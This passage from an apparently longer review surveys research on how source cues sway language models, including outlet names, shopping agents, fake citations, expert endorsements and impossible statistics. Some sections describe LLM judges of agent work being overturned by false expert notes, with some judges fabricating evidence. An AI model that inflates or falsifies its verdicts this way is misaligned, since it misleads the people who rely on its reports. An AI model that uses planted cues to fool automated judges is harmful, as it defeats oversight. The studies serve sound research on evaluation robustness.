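The scores ranged from 5.0% to 10.6%. At the highest score, about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article, so the imbalance was modest. Removing the outlets' names reduced it substantially, and swapping them almost completely reversed it. Most of the imbalance therefore came from the names, though the models still slightly preferred the left-leaning text. Telling models to avoid bias didn't solve the problem in either study.

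Dai and colleagues also asked the models to classify articles as left- or right-leaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 63.6% of the time from the text alone, 95.1% from the text and the outlet's name, and 99.8% from the name alone. The researchers take this as evidence that the models recognise an article's politics by its outlet and not by its content. But the comparison favours the name, because the correct answers came from ratings of whole outlets. A neutral report from a left-leaning outlet counted as left-leaning, even though no reader could reliably classify it that way from the text.

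### Agents choosing products, hotels and papers

In these news experiments, the researchers selected the articles. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let the models run their own searches. They tested twelve models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The models worked as agents, which take actions such as running web searches. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, some text and a web address.

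A popular site may have better items. To control for this, the researchers had another language model record which of the user's requirements each result met, without letting it see the sources. They then compared results that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

All twelve agents still preferred some sites and avoided others in each domain. Each favoured Walmart, selecting its products 11 to 25 percentage points more often than those from an average site. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, another hotel booking site.

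The researchers next compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. They measured how often the agent selected the worse item when it selected only one.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent selects the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These figures probably exaggerate the influence of the names themselves. The researchers classified sites as preferred or avoided from the same runs that produced the figures, so anything else that made a site's results attractive, such as fuller descriptions, would contribute to both the classification and the contrast.

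Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to address this problem. In the first, restoring hidden web addresses and site names raised the preferred sites' scores by 5.8 points on average and lowered the avoided sites' by 5.9. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. In the second, they swapped the sources of two items that met the same requirements. An item gained 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping, 9 to 21 in academic search and 3 to 24 in hotel search when it carried a preferred site's name instead of an avoided site's. A few of the hotel results weren't statistically significant.

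Agents may prefer a source partly because they use it to fill in missing information. Some justified choosing a product with no listed price by saying the shop was usually cheap. When the researchers gave both products the same suitable price, five models all chose the preferred shop less often, but the drop ranged from 3 to 28 points. Missing prices therefore explain much of the preference in some models and very little in others.

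Song and colleagues also showed that training can create such a preference even when it rewards only good choices. They trained three models to pick the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose its product 25% to 29% of the time, and an even split left them close to 50%. The training labels depended only on the products, but the models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut. This is similar to the experiments with random tags, where a source became influential because it was useful during training.

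### When the author changes the meaning

A stated author can affect a model's judgment for reasons other than trust. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country or an AI model.

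When no author was named, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On the same topics, it fell by 14.2 points in xAI's Grok 2 and 2.6 points in OpenAI's o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points wasn't significant.

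DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was given as "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system.

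Germani and Spitale suggest that these drops occur because the models infer what view a person from the author's country would hold and judge the statement against it. The models' explanations support this, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its rating. If they are right, the models were partly rating whether the statement was typical of its author. Low trust in the author can't easily explain the drops, because learning that an author is unreliable removes a reason to believe a statement but doesn't give a reader who already agrees with it a reason to reject it.

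Attribution to an AI model had much less effect. In three of the models, it lowered agreement by less than one point compared with giving no author, and in o3-mini it raised agreement slightly.

### When favouring an institution is correct

A civil registry is usually a better source for birth dates than an anonymous account, so a model may be right to favour it. Schuster and colleagues accept that trust in institutions is generally good, but add that lobbyists can capture an institution and that individuals from marginalised groups may be more credible than the official account. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

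The objection is strongest for the conflicts between tables, where the model has little besides the source to go on. It is weaker for the shopping agents, which sometimes passed over a product that met more of the user's requirements, though a shopper might have good reasons to prefer a familiar site that weren't among those requirements, such as easier returns. The objection doesn't apply to repetition, since a second copy of the same user's table isn't new evidence, however trustworthy the user is.

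Invented sources can show whether the type of source affects a model's answer when the model knows nothing about that particular source, but not how large the effect should be, because Sarah Kim has no real birth date and the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights has no track record. If the registry's name raises a model's confidence from 50% to 70%, that increase is correct only if registries are right in 70% of such disputes with social media users. To find out, researchers would need real disputes that someone later resolved, and they would need to rule out that the model remembered the outcomes.

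Because the sources are invented, the experiment also can't show how a model would treat a famous outlet whose name is associated with its politics and reputation. It doesn't test what a model would do if the registry's table contradicted itself either, since the tables are equally plausible.

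## Citations, references and claimed expertise

Questions with known answers test source cues more strictly than invented tables do, because researchers can attach an impressive source to a wrong answer and count how often a model chooses it. The cues in these tests are easy for any writer to add, such as a reference, an expert's endorsement or a mention of a "verified source". If writers add them as readily to false claims as to true ones, their likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader should ignore them.

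### Fake references and automated judges

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better, to test other models and to help train them. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added fabricated references to answers and found that these could disrupt the models' verdicts.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, repeated the test with six judges and 150 pairs of answers. They had a language model invent a plausible source for one answer in each pair, then measured how often the judge kept its original choice. Since a judge's choice can also vary when nothing has changed, the researchers measured how often it stayed the same on unchanged pairs.

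| Judge | Keeps its choice, nothing changed | Keeps its choice, fake reference added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |

The fake reference moved ChatGPT a lot and GPT-4 Turbo hardly at all. Web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations.

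These figures don't measure whether the verdicts got worse. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using 500 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They gave each wrong answer fabricated references and scholarly wording, and rewrote the correct one casually. For example, one question asked what happens to a phone left charging past 100%. The correct answer was that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die.

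Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Each judge scored lower on this bias than on any of the other six tested. When the wrong answers only sounded certain and the correct ones hesitant, the same judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%, so a confident tone can't explain the result. But the researchers changed both answers at once, so the effect of the references can't be separated from that of the register. They also don't report how the judges did on the original pairs, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the rewriting caused.

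*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that attaching fake authority to wrong answers raised the models' accuracy by 8% on one set of human preference data, perhaps because the claim prompted them to check again. But the models were more susceptible to fake authority on factual questions.

### True claims with false citations

FalseCite, a 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, paired fabricated citations only with false claims, so it couldn't show whether a citation can make a model doubt something true. AuthorityBench, which Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) describe in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, fills this gap by crossing true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Its 220,564 prompts cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and each claim also appears without a citation. Three models answered every prompt, and four answered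 a balanced subset of 15,000.

The benchmark's main measure is the "hallucination" rate, which is the share of responses, excluding refusals, that another model marks as hallucinations. That model, Qwen3-8B, reads each response along with the correct label and details of the citation. "Hallucination" is broader here than its usual meaning of making something up, because rejecting a true claim also counts. Each response is marked only yes or no, so the rate doesn't distinguish between rejecting a true claim and accepting it but saying something false about the citation.

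| Model | False claim, no citation | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21.0% | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 21.5% | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 13.0% | 16.3% |

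Khurana and colleagues found that adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by about 3 to 23 percentage points. This condition had the highest error rate in five of the seven models. The paper says it did in all seven, but in its own figures Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on false claims with no citation. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the models. In GPT-5.4 mini, real citations added 15.6 points and fabricated ones added 19.6, so most of the increase in that model came from having any citation.

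The benchmark doesn't test why fabricated citations raised error rates most on true claims, but deference to citations doesn't seem to be the reason. A model that deferred to them would accept more claims, and so make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini instead made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, with error rates on false claims falling by 6.5 points in Claude Haiku and 13.9 in Llama. A citation seems to make these three models more likely to reject a claim, whether it is true or false. In Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models, errors rose on both kinds of claim, which neither deference nor a greater tendency to reject claims would explain.

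If suspicion is the cause, a citation that doesn't fit its claim should do more harm, and some results support this. The worst results were on general knowledge, where an academic reference looks out of place beside a simple fact from Wikipedia. With fabricated citations, Llama's error rate on true general-knowledge claims was 77.9% and Claude Haiku's was 77.4%. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from another field. But Claude Haiku did no worse with citations from the wrong field, so poor fit can't be the whole explanation.

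The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. The fabricated citations named journals and other venues from four tiers of prestige, and error rates differed between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, in no consistent order. Khan and colleagues did find that models strongly favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* for health papers, but their models had to choose between two named journals, while AuthorityBench shows one citation at a time. Averaging could also hide an effect. If a famous journal made a model more willing to accept claims, errors would rise on false claims and fall on true ones, and the two changes would cancel out. The published prestige figures don't seem to separate true claims from false ones.

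The citation's position mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was the riskiest or second-riskiest format in five of the models, and giving only an author's name and a year was the safest in six.

### Wrong answers credited to experts

A claimed expert is an even cheaper cue than a reference, since the writer doesn't have to invent a title. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then asked each question again with one added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong. For each question, X stayed the same whoever was supposed to have chosen it. The researchers counted only switches away from a correct answer:

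adoption rate = correct answers that changed to X ÷ correct answers followed by a valid second answer

| Model | Expert | Majority | Student | Another AI | Source "correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

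Over all models, the rate was 41.1% for experts and 12.5% for majorities. To test whether any extra sentence would have the same effect, the researchers added a filler, "This question was selected from an evaluation set." Accuracy was 49.9% with the filler, 49.2% without it, and 30.0% with the mistaken expert. They don't report how often the filler moved a model to option X, so the smallest rates in the table may be ordinary instability. The low rates for students are also hard to interpret, because the English sentence said that the student "guessed" while everyone else "chose".

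A model is sometimes right to switch to a source's answer. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and option X 5%, so its answer is ahead by 12 to 1. A source that is right 90% of the time picks X with probability 0.9 if X is correct. If the model's answer is correct, the source errs 10% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine options, so it picks X with probability 0.011. The likelihood ratio is 81, which puts X ahead by almost 7 to 1. For a source that is right 20% of the time, the ratio is only 2.25, and the model should keep its answer.

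By this standard, Gemma responded sensibly to stated reliability. It adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was said to be right 20% of the time, 8.8% at 50% and 58.6% at 90%. Qwen's rate barely changed, staying between 25.9% and 28.2%. All four models followed "a subject expert" more often than a source with a stated record of 90%, even though the expert label gave no accuracy figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because the confidence intervals overlap for every model except Claude and each source had only one wording. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, which might have changed the results.

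The expert's rank matters too. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 open models on mathematical, legal and medical questions with endorsements from people at four levels of seniority. The table shows medical exam results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which answered 54.3% of the questions correctly without an endorsement.

| Who endorses an answer | Change in accuracy if the endorsed answer is right | Change if it is wrong |
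|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

A correct answer from a first-year student made the model less accurate, as if the student's choice counted against that answer. A physician's wrong answer also made the model more confident, concentrating its probability on fewer options. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. But they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of letting the models write, so the reasoning models may not have had the chance to reason.

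### Human experts and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models also favor answers from people over answers from other models. Four models answered yes-or-no questions after reading that one to nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, regardless of whether it was correct.

On reading comprehension, the tested models answered 10% to 12% of questions wrongly on their own. They repeated a wrong answer 16.0% of the time when it was attributed to nine language models and 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to nine experts. On moral judgments, the figures were 38.7% for language models and 63.9% for experts. Friends had about as much influence as language models, so the difference came from the label "expert" rather than from the source being human.

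For Llama 3.3, the researchers could measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the model's odds of giving that answer rose by a factor of about 2,900 on average. When nine language models gave the wrong answer, the odds rose by a factor of about 40. Even the larger shift often left the model's answer unchanged, because it had started out very confident.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answers. On reading comprehension, 91% of the changes they made went towards the human when the human was an expert, compared with 40% when the human was a friend.

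Language models don't favor human experts over every kind of machine. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but mostly picked the algorithm when they had to choose which to rely on. Even on the heart disease task, where they picked the algorithm least often, they picked it 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. The models included older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a prediction algorithm may have a better reputation than a chatbot.

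### Judges that don't mention the label

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, labelled answers as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, then judged them again with the labels swapped. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown", but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

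| Labels swapped | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and unknown | 7 points | 14 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| Human and language model | 4 points | 16 points | 6 points | 22 points |
| Language model and unknown | 4 points | 4 points | 5 points | 5 points |

*Each shift favours the label named first.*

Marioriyad and colleagues rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The order of the last three appears in both judges and both kinds of text, but with 100 pairs, a shift of 3 to 7 points could easily be chance. Placing "expert" first is an inference, because the researchers tested that label only in GPT-4o, only on explanations and only against "unknown". Its 18-point shift was larger than the 7-point shift for "human", but no judge compared the two labels directly.

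None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited clarity, completeness and other qualities of the text instead. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found judges openly favouring answers because they contained citations. A citation is easier to defend as a reason than a label, because it is part of the answer and looks like one of its merits. The format may also have made the judges less likely to mention labels, since they gave their verdict first and a brief reason afterwards. Either way, a judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether a label influenced its verdict.

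### Judges that can check for themselves

All these models had only the text in front of them and what they had learned in training. Deferring to an expert is harder to defend when a model can look up the answer. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving a database or fixing a bug. These judges can run code, query the database and open files. The researchers recorded each judge's usual verdict, then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

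When the usual verdict was correct, and the note therefore false, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. It affected all four judges in all five sets of tasks. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then failed the agent anyway because of the note.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's usual run. One of the three was also one of the four judges. In the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of the failures were cases of over-trust, where the judge investigated as usual, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then sided with the expert. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too early or made up evidence. The Claude judges were also more likely to defer to the expert when they had investigated for longer. Difficult cases probably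 take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't mean that investigating causes deference.

A note stating that the work contained an error had far more influence than one asking for a check, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". Crediting the statement to an expert had the largest effect, and crediting it to an earlier AI judge had the smallest. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than irrelevant text of the same length.

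The evidence still had some effect. The expert's true notes corrected 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's usual verdicts that were wrong, while false notes overturned 18% of those that were correct. This gap may be partly because the judge was less confident in its wrong verdicts. Across the judges, only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation.

### Could human preferences teach this?

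After pretraining, developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If people prefer answers with references without checking the references, the model could learn to favour them too.

People seem to trust text more when it cites sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted its answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random ones less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The links appeared as small numbers that showed a web address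 only when hovered over, and participants checked them for just 9.8% of answers, so most never had a chance to notice that a link was irrelevant.

Preference data show the same weakness. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people choosing between answers from models that search the web, estimated how strongly citations were associated with an answer being chosen. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A developer who trained a model on these choices would reward both kinds of citation almost equally.

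The effect of citations depends on who judges the answers. Researchers who compared answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025) favoured relevant and correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, controlling for length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while citing a wider spread of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. Of the four language models that judged the same pairs, the one trained specifically to predict preferences penalised extra citations most, by 12.8 points. Preference training evidently doesn't always lead models to favour more references.

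These preferences could teach a model to add citations to its own answers without making it trust a citation in a user's prompt. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that preference training rewards deference to whatever the prompt contains, including an expert's opinion, but they offer this only as a plausible mechanism. Pretraining could produce the same deference if claims credited to experts in web text are more often right. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the expert and citation tests on one model before and after preference training, then training further copies on preferences from people who had checked every reference. None of these studies did this, so preference training remains only a possible cause.

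## Formal writing and the appearance of rigour

Neutral prose, technical terms, a described method or precise statistics may make a claim look reliable even without a fake reference or an expert's endorsement. These features are harder to assess than a label, because a described method is real evidence if the writer used it. An early experiment found that formal touches hardly affected language models, but later ones found large effects. Much of the difference comes from what each experiment changed.

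### Edits to real web pages

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They found pages on both sides through Google and took the most relevant passage from each, usually a few hundred words. They left out web addresses and dates, so the models saw only the text.

A model read one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then answered the question using only those two. Each passage faced at least five opponents, in both orders:

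win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the passage's answer ÷ all comparisons involving the passage

The researchers then had a language model edit the "yes" passages. Some edits changed the style by adding scientific references or by making the text more objective, technical or confident. Others made the passage more relevant to the question. The simplest relevance edit put "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, at the top. Other relevance edits added sentences full of keywords, emphasised the parts that answered the question, or inserted one sentence that made the answer obvious. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

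Compared with the control, the style edits had no effect or lowered the win rate, while the relevance edits raised it substantially. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

The conclusion about relevance is convincing for the opening line, which announces a topic and adds no evidence. It is less convincing for the inserted sentence, which did more than signal relevance. When the question was whether producing bottled water uses more water than the bottle holds, the sentence added a new claim by stating that it does.

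The style edits also changed more than style. In one published example, a passage describes a landline as "probably more secure than a cell phone". In the objective rewrite, landlines only "may offer more secure communication". The new version is more neutral, but it also argues less strongly for its answer, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the tone.

The models were GPT-4, an early version of Claude and three open models from the Llama 2 generation. Their ratings of a passage's credibility, from one to five, had little relation to its win rate.

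### One analyst against three other sources

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested newer models on short messages instead of web pages. The model acts as an assistant in a workplace chat and must answer with a single estimate of a quantity after a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party give different estimates of it. The quantity is a company's customer retention in the venture capital version, the return on advertising in the marketing version, and disease prevalence in the public health version.

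Only the analyst's message changes in style. It has six versions, shown here for venture capital:

| Version | What accompanies the analyst's estimate of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A mention of "my churn model" |
| Suitable method | 18 months of customer records, 2,400 accounts, a correction for making several comparisons |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
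| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable jargon | A "heteroskedasticity adjustment" and a cohort baseline, with n = 2,400 |
| Unsuitable jargon, fit statistic | The same, with R² = 0.89 |

Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed with one another, whether the thread disclosed conflicts of interest, and whether it emphasised the senior colleague's position. This gave 2,304 conditions per field, and they ran more than a million trials in all.

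They measured the analyst's influence with the *Source Preference Index*:

index = (model's estimate − mean of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − mean of the other sources)

Suppose the analyst says 75% and the other three sources say 45%, 48% and 45%, a mean of 46%. If the model answers 65%, the index is (65 − 46) ÷ (75 − 46) = 19 ÷ 29, or about 0.66. The index is 0 if the model answers 46%, the mean without the analyst, and 1 if it answers 75%, the analyst's figure. Averaging all four figures gives 53.25% and an index of 0.25.

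When the analyst was the only dissenter, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average over a bare claim. The increase ranged from 0.24 in Qwen3 32B to 0.67 in OLMo 3.1, both open models. Most of the increase came from the description of the method, and the rest came from the statistics.

This much is reasonable, since the other sources offer bare figures and an analyst who has examined 2,400 accounts probably knows more than a colleague with a hunch. The important question is whether statistics that can't be right still make the analyst more credible.

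### The impossible interval

A 95% confidence interval shows how far an estimate could plausibly be off because of chance in the sample. For a share of 75% among 2,400 accounts, the usual margin is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is only 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. Reaching that precision would take about 8 million accounts.

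When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the narrow interval in 95% to 100% of cases. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the researchers counted a review as correct only if it named the specific flaw.

In the thread, the impossible statistics still helped the analyst. Pradhan and Goley compared the extra influence they produced with the extra influence of valid ones:

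share recovered = (index with impossible statistics − index with no statistics) ÷ (index with valid statistics − index with no statistics)

Across all models and fields, the share was about 74%. It should be zero or negative for a reader who noticed the flaw, since giving an impossible number is no better than giving none.

To rule out a simple preference for precise figures, the researchers also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the analyst with a bare claim.

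The average was 74%, but results differed widely between fields. The marketing flaw was a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the smallest possible p-value for that test is 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. No model identified this flaw more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing the message alone. A model that can't recognize the flaw has no reason to discount the number, and a smaller p-value looks like stronger evidence. Most of the models more easily identified the public health flaw, a correlation of 0.97 where measurement error allows at most about 0.75.

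Venture capital is therefore the fairest test of whether models apply what they have learned. For each field, Pradhan and Goley measured how far the model's estimate moved when they switched a source between its high and low figures. They then calculated the analyst's share of the total movement, which would be 25% if the model weighted all sources equally.

| Venture capital | Method, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
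|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

*These shares average over all patterns of agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the index for a lone dissenter.*

In venture capital, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 treated the impossible interval almost exactly like no interval, while the other three models gave it some weight, but less than a valid one. In marketing and public health, the analyst influenced all six models at least as much with impossible statistics as with valid ones. Pradhan and Goley's claim that models ignore whether numbers are valid is therefore too broad for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 in venture capital.

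Those three may still be too generous. An analyst who reports an impossible interval gives readers a reason to doubt the rest of the message, just as the Northvale Institute does when its page contradicts itself. By this measure, the models stopped giving extra credit for statistics but didn't trust the method any less.

In their written reasoning, the models similarly acted only partly on their doubts. In venture capital, Sonnet questioned the interval in 29% of its reasoning traces, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Sonnet called the interval suspicious, then settled on 52% to 55%, an index of at least 0.8. An index that high reflects little of the doubt Sonnet had expressed, even if the interval might have been a typing error in otherwise sound work.

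### Jargon, conflicts of interest and agreement

Unsuitable jargon barely changed the models' estimates compared with a bare claim. However, OLMo named the analyst who used jargon as the most credible source 78% of the time, up from 9% for a bare claim.

Pradhan and Goley attribute the failure of jargon to its poor fit with the task. But the suitable description also gives more detail about the data, including its source and the period it covers. Testing a description with an unsuitable method but equally detailed data would show whether the models were responding to the method or to the detail.

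Disclosing a conflict of interest shifted the index by only 0.018, and emphasising the senior colleague's position didn't shift it at all. Mammen and colleagues found large effects of seniority on medical questions, but the cues in the chat were much subtler than theirs. The chat might mention that a bank's analyst had priced the company's previous funding round, leaving the model to infer why that mattered. The seniority cue was little more than a reference to a committee meeting.

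The analyst's presentation mattered most when nobody else agreed. Pradhan and Goley warn that this makes models easiest to manipulate when independent judgment is most needed. They also caution against comparing the index across levels of agreement. If the senior colleague and the bank move to 85% and 82%, the mean of the other sources rises from 46% to 70.7%, and the gap between them and the analyst shrinks from 29 points to 4.3. Trusting the analyst more can then hardly change a sensible estimate, so some of the drop in influence would occur with any good method of combining estimates.

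### What the models represent

To see what information the models had encoded, Pradhan and Goley trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo at the end of the prompt. They trained each probe on one field and tested it on another, so that memorising the wording wouldn't help. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, and guessing gives 0.5.

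| What the probe distinguishes | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable methods from unsuitable jargon, in the thread | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, in the thread | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, message alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The scores for methods stayed high after controls for message length and the density of technical terms. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models represent the type of method in a general way, but that the signal for invalid numbers disappears when there are several sources to combine.

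The scores for the message alone need careful interpretation because they count a consistently wrong probe as a success. A probe trained on public health ranked the venture capital examples in exactly the reverse order, which suggests that these models have no common representation of "impossible number" even when they read a single claim. Some signal also remains in the thread. A probe trained and tested on venture capital alone scored 0.995 in OLMo, although it may only have detected unusual digits.

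A probe can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. For this the researchers used a form of *activation patching*, which copies internal activations from one run into another to test what they cause. They added noise to the analyst's description, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and recorded the expected first digit of the model's estimate:

recovery = (restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy)

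If noise lowers the expected digit from 7 to 5 and restoration raises it to 6.5, the recovery is 0.75. Restoring the description in Qwen's lower layers recovered much of the estimate. Around layers 46 to 52 of 64, the influence moved to the position where the model writes its answer. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical.

A separate analysis added up the direct contribution of each component to the analyst's answer. Unsuitable jargon reduced the total, while impossible statistics didn't.

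These results show that the description causes the shift in the estimate. They are weaker evidence of why the model doesn't penalise the impossible numbers, because a model that gives similar answers to two messages will tend to have similar curves for both. The tracing also covers only the model's state before any reasoning. The same pattern of answers appeared with reasoning on and off, so the early state may be what matters, but the researchers didn't trace the reasoning.

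### Clinical notes and social media

*Medical False Statements*, by Dennstädt, describes a study by Omar and colleagues (2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted 46.1% of the false medical claims in clinical notes, but about 8.9% of those in Reddit posts.

The two sets contained different claims, so clinical language may not explain the whole gap, although Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says that wording matters more to these models than correctness. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, each note was a real hospital discharge summary with one invented recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. The Reddit set consisted of common health myths. The models' training data probably included many corrections of these myths but none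 of the invented recommendations, which also appeared among true statements about a patient. To measure the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same false claim in both a note and a post.

In a cleaner comparison within the study, the researchers gave the same claims different justifications. Saying that many people supported a claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average, while saying that an experienced senior clinician confirmed it raised acceptance. This agrees with Ravikiran and Vohra's finding that experts sway models more than majorities do.

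Models also differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some others accepted more than 60%. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that models trained specifically for medicine consistently did worse than general ones. One medical model accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

### News in another outlet's style

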